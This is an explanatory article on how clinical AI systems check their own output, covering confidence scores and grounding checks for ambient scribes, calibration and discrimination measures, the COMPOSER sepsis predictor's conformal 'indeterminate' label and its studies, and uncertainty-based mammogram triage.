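# Self-verifying AI systems in healthcare: confidence estimates, checks against source records and warnings to clinicians

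## What a clinical AI system can check about itself, and how the checks are scored

Hospitals and general practices use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients are developing sepsis, read mammograms, answer medical questions and write up consultations. Developers design some of these systems to check their own output before a clinician acts on it, because a wrong output usually looks just like a right one. These systems attach an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, compare a generated sentence with the patient's record, or hold back a result that fails such a check.

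The checks can miss errors, and they can flag so much correct output that the flags are no longer useful. Researchers measure both problems with a few statistics, most of which come from diagnostic testing.

### From the consultation to the signed note

An ambient scribe is software that drafts the clinical note from the speech in a consultation. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the product usually records the speech, converts it to a transcript, generates a summary and enters the summary in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders.

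Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking ramipril, a blood pressure medicine, two weeks ago because it made her cough, but the draft note reads "Takes ramipril daily". The software can test this sentence in two ways before the doctor sees it, then show, flag or withhold it depending on the results.

One test uses a confidence score, a number that the system attaches to its output to show how likely that output is to be correct. The system can compute the score from the probabilities the model gave to each word, prompt the model to rate its own answer, or generate the note several times and count how often the ramipril sentence comes out the same way. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared all three kinds of method on medical questions. None of them needs an outside source, which makes them easy to apply but also limits them, since a model that repeats the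 same mistake every time will get a high score for consistency.

A grounding check tests whether a given source, such as the transcript, the EHR or a cited web page, supports the generated statement. The checker is often a judge model, a language model that assesses text written by a person or another model. In the ramipril case, the transcript contradicts the draft, so a working grounding check would find the conflict.

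Neither result has any effect until the software uses it to decide whether to show the sentence unchanged, flag it or withhold it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of summaries of stroke-treatment reports, suggests giving every generated statement a confidence score and flagging or suppressing those that fall below a set threshold. Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to give an answer, and deferral when it passes the case to a human to decide.

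After these checks, the clinician is still the usual safeguard. The NHS England guidance tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve every output before any further action. A companion page, NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes those users responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record. This is reasonable because the doctor was in the room and may remember what the patient said. But the guidance also lists automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, among the risks to manage, so the safeguard depends on how well clinicians detect errors. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, notes that the time spent verifying can offset the time that AI drafting saves. A good self-check would direct the doctor's limited attention to the sentences that need it.

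### Why a language model writes fluent false statements

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. A large model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and a model without that fact can still produce a grammatical date.

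Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put this argument into mathematical form in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They proved that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, they showed in a simplified setting that the share of false answers is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

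Later training removes many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this improvement. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never scores lower by guessing than by abstaining. Developers choose between models partly on these scores.

The birthday argument concerns facts that a model has to recall, but a scribe can misstate a transcript even when it has the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, reports asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. Supplying the right source therefore helps with recall but does not guarantee a faithful summary. Taxonomies class hallucinations as intrinsic when they contradict the prompt and extrinsic when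 they contradict the training data or outside reality.

Models have improved a great deal since those trials. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields that include health. The most accurate model on the test as of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. It answers the remaining fifth or so wrongly or does not answer them in full.

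### Unsupported claims and omissions

An unsupported claim, which many papers call a hallucination or a confabulation, is a generated statement that its source does not bear out. An omission is a fact established in the source that the generated text leaves out. Every summary leaves out some facts, so someone has to judge which ones matter. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts a statement as a hallucination only if the reference text neither contains nor implies it, and a missing fact as an omission only if the patient needs it for safe care.

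In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, under 18 set-ups. Two clinicians compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, to find unsupported statements and omissions, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were unsupported. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the notes left out. The reviewers rated an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of the unsupported sentences and 16.7% of the omissions as major.

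Asgari and colleagues counted 286 major omissions and 84 major unsupported sentences. They conclude that unsupported claims are more dangerous than omissions, which is true sentence for sentence but not in total. Similarly, in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used a summary tool inside a working EHR gave written feedback on 147 occasions. When they found a summary inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Human-written notes are not a gold standard either, as Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions in the average note.

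Support also differs from truth. If a patient mistakenly tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, the transcript fully supports a note that records the allergy, but the note is false. If the draft mentions her diabetes, which nobody discussed that day, the statement is true but the transcript does not support it, though her EHR may. A grounding check measures agreement with one chosen source, so it misses that source's mistakes. In the chart review study, one summary changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, to "severe". Comparing the summary with the chart could expose that change, but not an error in a cardiologist's original judgement.

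### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove correct. A system that states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if 90 of them are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over the whole range of confidence. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by their confidence scores, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

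ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number. Suppose the system above gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. That bin has no gap and each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 10 points, or 0.10. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of confidence signals inside models that answer medical questions, treats an ECE below 0.05 as the usual mark of good calibration.

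Calibration matters most when someone reads the score as a probability. Kalai and colleagues calculate how confident a system should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses L points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). When an error loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The overconfident system would answer because its stated confidence is 90%, but it should abstain because it is right only 70% of the time.

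### Discrimination

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. If a system answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the scores don't help a doctor identify the 30 wrong answers.

The missing property is discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The system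 that attaches 70% to everything gets 0.5 because all its pairs are ties.

A system can also rank its answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to each of its 70 correct answers and 0.98 to each of its 30 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1.0 but its ECE is nearly 29 points. This is easier to fix than poor ranking, because developers can rescale the scores afterwards using cases with known answers. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the AUROC, so it can't fix poor ranking.

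Real models show the same split. Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties. They took their main confidence measure from entropy, which describes how widely repeated answers to one question spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the repeated answers that agree on answer i. (Semantic entropy is this formula applied after grouping answers by meaning.) The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC and was among the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology it answered only about 51% of questions correctly, yet its scores separated right from wrong better than those of any other model.

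*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about medical images. One scoring method was among the best at discrimination on 11 of 12 models and among the worst calibrated on several of them. The paper recommends favouring discrimination when the score sets an abstention threshold, and calibration when clinicians will see the number. That seems right, provided developers who rely on discrimination alone set the threshold by testing it on past cases, because an uncalibrated score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of being right.

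### Flags and false alarms

Once a developer sets a threshold, the score becomes a yes-or-no flag. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. For a sepsis predictor or a mammogram reader, which looks for disease, sensitivity instead means the share of sick patients the system identifies. A stricter check catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC is the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold.

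A third measure, positive predictive value, is the share of flags that turn out to be right, and it is the one clinicians notice in practice. It depends heavily on how common errors are. At the 1.47% rate of unsupported claims that Asgari and colleagues found, 147 of 10,000 note sentences would be unsupported. A check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag about 132 of them, along with about 493 of the 9,853 sound sentences. Its positive predictive value would be only 21%, so a doctor who followed up the flags would find nothing wrong nearly four times out of five.

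If a quarter of the sentences were unsupported, the same check would have a positive predictive value of 86%. Published hallucination rates vary even more widely, from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries. A developer who tests a check on notes full of errors will therefore report a much higher positive predictive value than a clinic will see if most of its notes are sound.

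### Coverage and error

A system that can abstain or defer must trade off coverage, the share of cases it decides, against accuracy on those cases. Suppose a system would make 100 errors if it decided all of 1,000 cases, an error rate of 10%. If it decided only the 700 cases with the highest confidence, it might make 14 errors, or 2%, and the cases with the other 86 errors would go to a human. At 90% coverage, it might make 54 errors, or 6%. These gains depend entirely on discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.5, the 700 chosen cases would contain about 70 errors, and the error rate would stay at 10%.

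A low error rate therefore means little on its own, because a system that decides no cases makes no errors. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports the share of cases cleared automatically (70% in the example), the accuracy on those cases (98%), the share of errors caught for review (86%) and the share missed (14%). Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to hold errors to a chosen rate, is one way to manage the trade-off between deciding more cases and making fewer errors.

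OpenAI compared two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A simple self-check can make a model safer. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

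Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" differently, as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, so it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The 4% is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, so a low rate does not require wide knowledge.

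All these figures apply only to the kind of cases they were measured on. Distribution shift, a difference between the patients or data a system was built on and those it is now used on, can change any of them, and so can a change of subject within a single test. Testoni and Calixto found that on harder types of question, models made more errors and their confidence scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On questions about procedures and operations, the most accurate model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, had the worst calibration and discrimination of the models they compared.

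## A sepsis predictor that can answer "indeterminate"

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment works best when started early, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so some hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk from the EHR. Distribution shift is a particular problem for such software because hospitals admit different patients and order blood tests at different rates, so a model built on one hospital's data may do badly at another. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that a predictor from the EHR company Epic performed much worse on their patients than Epic had reported, as Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues recount in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024).

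Researchers at UC San Diego built COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor that abstains when a patient's data look unlike its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, which labels such cases "indeterminate" and raises no alert for them.

### How COMPOSER computes a risk

COMPOSER runs once an hour for each patient. Its inputs are 34 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate and white blood cell count, and six background facts, such as age and length of stay. Nobody repeats every test every hour, so the software carries the last result forward, and it fills in the average for any test the patient has not yet had. It then gives each measurement a weight that falls with age:

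weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × h / 24)))

Here h is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number COMPOSER learns for each kind of measurement. A new result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a day-old result has a weight of about 0.54, and the weight approaches zero as the result gets older. COMPOSER expresses results as distances from the average, so a low weight moves an old result towards the average.

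This weighting is meant to keep the model from predicting sepsis from how often staff take measurements instead of from the results. Doctors test sicker patients more often, so a model could learn to rely on that frequency, and it would then fail at a hospital with different testing habits.

A small neural network condenses the weighted values into 40 numbers. The conformal check, explained below, compares these with two reference sets of hours from the training patients, one of septic hours (those in the run-up to sepsis) and one of non-septic hours. If the new hour resembles neither set, COMPOSER labels it indeterminate and does not calculate a risk. Otherwise, another neural network turns the 40 numbers into a risk between 0 and 1, and COMPOSER raises an alert if the risk exceeds a threshold, which the developers set to give 80% sensitivity on the training patients.

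### Deriving the conformal p-value

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and researchers also apply this form to language models. COMPOSER uses the same reasoning to test whether a new case resembles earlier ones.

The test needs a score for how unusual each case is. COMPOSER measures how similar a case's 40 numbers are to those of every other case in the reference set, adds up the similarities and reverses the sign, so a higher score means a more unusual case.

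Now suppose that n reference patients and one new patient all come from the same population. Rank all n + 1 of them from most to least unusual. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others, she is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions, so her chance of being among the k most unusual is k / (n + 1), leaving ties aside. The p-value is her position written as a share of the whole group, in the form that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*:

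p = (1 + number of reference patients at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the new patient herself. If 2 of 99 reference patients are at least as unusual as she is, p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. She is the third most unusual of 100, and a patient who belonged to the group would rank third or higher only 3% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects her. If 8 reference patients were at least as unusual, p would be 0.09 and she would go on to the risk calculation.

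A threshold of 0.05 therefore rejects any patient who ranks in the top five out of 100. Of the patients who do belong, 5% will rank that high and be wrongly rejected. This error rate is the same whatever the data look like and however crude the score is, but a crude score will catch fewer of the patients who really are different.

### What the 5% covers

The derivation requires exchangeability, which Shafer and Vovk (2007) define in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* as the condition that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. This condition holds when patients are drawn independently from one unchanging population, but it may fail after a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or during a new epidemic.

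Even when exchangeability holds, the 5% applies to the procedure rather than to any one patient. Shafer and Vovk note that, for prediction in general, the stated confidence is a true probability only before anyone has seen the data. Once a patient has a p-value of 0.03, the theory doesn't give the chance that she is truly unfamiliar. Bates and colleagues add that the 5% is an average over all the reference sets a hospital might have drawn. A real hospital has only one set, and with an unlucky one it could reject too many patients for as long as it uses the system. They offer a stricter p-value that protects a chosen share of users from this, though it sometimes misses more outliers.

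The guarantee doesn't protect subgroups either. Suppose 1,000 patients belong to the population and the test wrongly rejects 50 of them, which is the guaranteed rate of 5%. All 50 could come from the 100 who are on dialysis, whose blood results are unusual but well understood. Half of the dialysis patients would then get no risk score, even though the test met its overall guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) discusses the same problem for methods that predict a range of values, and explains why it has no general fix. Without further assumptions about the data, a method that met its guarantee for every kind of patient would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

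The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unfamiliar patients the test catches, or whether the risk scores of accepted patients are right. The test can detect a distribution shift that makes the inputs look unusual, but not one that only changes how ordinary-looking inputs relate to sepsis. If a new infection led to sepsis without the usual changes in temperature and white cell count, patients with it would resemble the non-septic reference cases and could receive low risk scores.

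*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, tests for that kind of failure. It calibrates 50 models so that their prediction sets should contain the right answer 90% of the time, then compares the actual rate on held-out validation data with the rate on a separate test set. A hospital can make the same comparison, but only after it learns which patients had the disease.

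### The 2021 development study

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients in six cohorts, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments, at UC San Diego and Emory University. Its AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953. These results come from stored records of 2014 to 2020 and describe the original model, not what a hospital would run today, but they remain the main evidence on the indeterminate label.

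| Setting | Non-septic hours labelled indeterminate | Septic hours labelled indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

These shares are far above 5%, and distribution shift cannot be the main reason. One of the intensive care cohorts was a random fifth of the same San Diego patients who supplied the training data, and COMPOSER still rejected about a quarter of its non-septic hours. A more likely reason is that the developers selected the hours in the reference sets instead of drawing them at random. They searched for cut-offs on missing data and prediction error that gave the best results on past cases, with extra weight on not missing sepsis, and kept only the hours that met them. New patients are not exchangeable with a selected group, so the 5% guarantee does not apply to COMPOSER. The 0.05 threshold is in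 effect a tuned setting, and the "indeterminate" label is closer to a filter for data quality than to a calibrated test for outliers. The label may still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come entirely from test results.

COMPOSER's false-alarm results look impressive. In Emory's intensive care units, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network with the same inputs. In a full 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The reduction was 85.5% in intensive care and 77.9% in the emergency department.

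It is unclear how much of this reduction is due to the label, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements and was trained differently. If false alarms were spread evenly over non-septic hours, setting aside a quarter of those hours would remove only a quarter of the false alarms. Either the false alarms were concentrated in the unfamiliar hours or other parts of the design caused much of the reduction. The positive predictive value in intensive care barely rose, from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is puzzling because such a large cut in false alarms should raise it sharply if the system still catches as much sepsis.

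### Are the indeterminate patients the ones in danger?

A patient with strange or missing data may be the one who most needs attention, but COMPOSER raises no alarm when it labels a case indeterminate. The 2021 data partly address this concern. Septic hours were about half as likely as non-septic hours to be labelled indeterminate, and in the median cohort only 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours labelled that way. COMPOSER failed to raise a timely alarm for 4% to 9.5% of septic patients, depending on the cohort, so most misses came from low scores rather than the indeterminate label.

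Emory's emergency cohort included 14,454 septic patients, and 1.1% of them would be about 160 people. The measure does not capture delay, since a patient does not count as rejected if the first few septic hours were indeterminate but the last one triggered an alert.

A rough calculation suggests that indeterminate hours are less likely to be septic than the hours COMPOSER scores, but more likely to be septic than those in which it raises no alarm. About 3% of hours in Emory's intensive care units were septic, or 300 in every 10,000. If COMPOSER rejected 13% of the septic hours and 26% of the others, rates from the middle of the ranges in the table, it would label 2,561 hours indeterminate, and 39 of these (1.5%) would be septic. Among the hours it scored, 3.5% would be septic. Of the hours in which it raised no alarm, only about 0.9% were septic. A nurse who sees no alert cannot tell whether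 the hour is indeterminate.

The objection is therefore a weak claim about where sepsis occurs but a stronger criticism of the design. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that staff could order more blood tests when data are missing. They also suggest tracking the overall rate of indeterminate cases as a sign that the model needs retraining. The first suggestion seems the better use of the label, because it would give staff something to do for the patient being assessed.

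### The 2024 deployment study

UC San Diego Health turned on COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose risk score exceeded the threshold, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the score. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

They report that the death rate in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, which corresponds to 22 extra survivors. The observed fall was smaller, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The larger figure compares 9.5% with 11.4%, a statistical model's estimate of the death rate without COMPOSER. The model was fitted to data from the earlier months, using season, age, severity of illness and other factors, and then projected forward. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the model's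 projection that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The 95% interval for the expected rate ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, so the observed rate was only just below it.

Some benefit is plausible, because the share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. But the study had no comparison group from the same months, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The launch also came with staff training and frequent feedback to nurses, which might have improved sepsis care on their own. Four of the researchers co-founded a company that sells decision-support tools, according to UC San Diego Health.

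The design provides even less evidence about the indeterminate label. Every patient after the launch got the whole package of predictor, label, alert and training, and nobody received alerts from a version without the label. The study reports no results for indeterminate cases and did not examine how the alerts affected patients without sepsis, whom the label is meant to spare from false alarms. Withholding an alert could help septic patients only indirectly, by keeping false alarms rare enough that nurses act on the real ones. Testing that would require randomly assigning patients or departments to versions with and without the label. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 systematic review, cites COMPOSER as one example in arguing that good prediction does not automatically benefit patients.

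The hospital also monitored for distribution shift in ways that did not depend on the conformal check. A dashboard tracked the median of every input, and staff measured sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, with a plan to retrain the model if either fell too far. Measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value can reveal shifts that leave the inputs looking normal. This became more important when UC San Diego Health extended COMPOSER to many inpatient units because, according to the 2021 paper, the original model was not optimised for wards outside intensive care, where staff take measurements at different rates.

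### Reading the notes in borderline cases

COMPOSER's most direct successor is COMPOSER-LLM, which Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. It adds a language model that searches the clinical notes when COMPOSER's risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Above 0.75, the system alerts without searching them.

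In the borderline range, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, checks three times for each of several signs, such as fever, low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection, and the system takes the majority answer. A separate calculator then uses Bayes' rule to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, according to how well each fits the signs. The system alerts if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Asking the language model outright whether the patient had sepsis gave a sensitivity of 34.4% on past cases, against 72.1% for the ranking method.

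The researchers then ran COMPOSER-LLM on live data for six weeks in 2024 without showing its alerts to staff. Across 754 emergency visits, it had the same sensitivity as COMPOSER alone (70.8%) and a higher positive predictive value (58.2%, compared with 25.1%). However, the scoring rule makes these results look better than they are, because an alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the system could send an alert in practice that the study would not count as a false alarm.

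Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Springer Nature Communities' *COMPOSER-LLM* uses this to claim an "effective" positive predictive value above 80%. That figure is generous, since an infection is not sepsis, though a doctor would probably want to know about it.

COMPOSER-LLM does not address the indeterminate cases. A score of 0.6 means the patient passed the conformal check and the prediction is borderline. An indeterminate patient has no score, so the language model never searches the patient's notes, even though notes might help most when the measurements are missing or unusual.

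*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) uses COMPOSER's score for a different decision. It combines the score with a predictor of shock, the dangerous fall in blood pressure that sepsis can cause, to sort 34,087 patients with suspected sepsis at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. In San Diego, 23.2% of patients with high scores on both died or went into hospice care, compared with 1.9% of those with low scores on both. In the low-risk group, deaths were similar whether antibiotics came early or late, which suggests that doctors could take more time to diagnose these patients. The four risk groups include all 29,765 San Diego patients in the analysis, with no separate group for indeterminate cases.

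In June 2026 the same team turned from predicting sepsis to checking how it is treated. UC San Diego Health's *Study: Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (2026) describes language models that review charts against a 63-step US quality measure for sepsis treatment. Emergency department leaders review the results and pass them on to the treating doctors, often while the patient is still in hospital.

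## Mammogram software that decides alone only when confident

When COMPOSER labels a patient indeterminate, staff receive no alert. Breast screening has a better fallback for uncertain cases, because in most European countries two radiologists already read every mammogram. Software can decide alone on the exams it is likely to get right and leave the rest to the radiologists.

In the Netherlands, the two radiologists decide independently whether to recall a woman, meaning send her to hospital for more tests. If they disagree, one of them looks at the exam again and may ask a third radiologist to decide. Gommers reports in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026) that the Dutch programme screened 874,391 women in 2024, recalled 2.3% of them and found 6,303 cancers. About two in three recalled women did not have cancer. Doctors also find some 2,200 cancers a year in women whose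 last screening, within the previous two years, was negative.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a way to share this work in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in *Radiology* in August 2025. Their software gives each exam a probability of malignancy, on a scale of 1 to 100, and an uncertainty value. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Otherwise the software decides alone, recalling the woman if the probability of malignancy exceeds a second threshold and reporting the exam as normal if it does not.

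### Choosing a measure of uncertainty

The software first marks suspicious regions in the images. A neural network then scores each region, and the software combines the results into one score for the exam. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, explains that the researchers measured uncertainty only in the scoring step, because the first step overlooks few suspicious regions.

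The researchers compared eight measures of the software's confidence. Some used the network's output directly, while others used Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same region many times with random parts of the network switched off. Some measures covered only the most suspicious region, while others covered all regions.

The best was the entropy of the mean score of the most suspicious region. Here entropy measures the spread over only two possible answers, malignant or not:

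H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the mean probability p is 0.02, H = 0.078 + 0.020, or about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If p is 0.40, H = 0.367 + 0.306, or about 0.67 nats. The maximum is 0.69, at p = 0.5. Some of the study's published values are above 0.69, so it probably used base-2 logarithms, which give a maximum of 1.

This measure depends only on the mean of the repeated scores, not on how much they disagree. Scores of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 have the same mean as scores of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70, so they have the same entropy, although the second set varies far more. An earlier study by the same team, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), compared this kind of measure with measures of variation on 6,477 suspicious regions and found little difference. At the radiologists' specificity (the share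 of harmless regions correctly classed as harmless), the network's sensitivity was 92.1% for all regions and about 97% for the more certain half, whichever measure was used to select that half.

To choose between the eight measures, researchers in the 2025 study used half of the data to look for the two thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. Only three of the measures let the software take over any exams under those conditions.

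### What the split achieved

The data came from 41,469 screening exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. They included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. The researchers set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

| Strategy | Exams read by radiologists | Women recalled per 1,000 exams | Cancers found per 1,000 exams |
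|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Split by uncertainty | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| Split by malignancy score | 91.1% | Similar to double reading | Similar to double reading |
| Software alone | 0% | 52.8 | Similar to double reading |

The 332 cancers found at screening amount to 8.0 per 1,000 exams, so the detection rates in the table must be based on a narrower count. The comparison between strategies still shows that software working alone had to recall more than twice as many women as the strategy that let it decide only when confident, to find a similar number of cancers.

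Almost all of the reduction in radiologists' reading comes from exams the software reports as normal. In the uncertainty split, the software decided 381 of every 1,000 exams alone. It recalled about 4.5 of them, which made up 19.0% of all recalls, and reported about 376 as normal. In *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the software's recalls. That would add less than half a percentage point to the share of exams they read.

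Having radiologists review the software's recalls might also lead to some cancers being missed, though, because they might overrule correct recalls. When the software recalls women on its own, it can find cancers that radiologists would have missed, and these offset the ones it wrongly clears. This may help explain the poor result for the split by malignancy score, which sent the highest scores to radiologists and cleared the rest. Under that strategy the software never recalled anyone on its own, so it could not make up for the cancers it cleared. The 61.9% figure may therefore not hold for the researchers' recommended variant, in which the software decides alone only on exams with a low score and high certainty.

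### Accuracy when certain and when uncertain

The software's AUROC was 0.96 on the exams it classed as certain and 0.87 on the others. Some of this gap follows from the method. Exams classed as certain have low entropy, which means their probabilities are near 0 or near 1, and these two extremes are easy to rank. Scores in the uncertain group are closer together, which makes them harder to rank.

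Comparing the software with radiologists on the same exams is more informative. At equal specificity, the software found 85.4% of the cancers in the certain group and double reading found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. That group had 9.8 cancers per 1,000 exams, or only about 77 cancers in the test half, so the gap is about three cancers. The study was too small to rule out a larger gap. In the uncertain group, the software did worse than the radiologists.

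The software would have confidently cleared only one cancer that radiologists had found. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The case was difficult for radiologists too, since one saw no sign of cancer and the other rated the breast suspicious. The software gave the exam a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57. The software alone would also have cleared two women with invasive cancers, whose scores were 40 and 44. Because their uncertainty values were 0.86 and 0.98, the split would have sent both exams to radiologists.

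The count of one missed cancer leaves out those that the radiologists had also missed. "Certain" also overstates the software's confidence in that one case. If the values are in base 2, an uncertainty of 0.57 corresponds to a mean probability of about 0.13 that the region was malignant. The researchers set the threshold to save as much reading as possible at the same overall detection rate, not to ensure that each cleared exam was almost certainly normal.

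Verboom told RSNA that the malignancy score is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Entropy doesn't remove this problem, since it is calculated from the network's own probability. If the network consistently gives a cancer a probability of 0.02, the entropy is low and the software clears the exam.

All these results come from past exams, so they cannot show how radiologists would behave if they read only the uncertain ones. They also come from one screening unit, one model and one manufacturer's mammography machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably won't carry over directly to other countries. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each exam, and the recall rate is about 10%.

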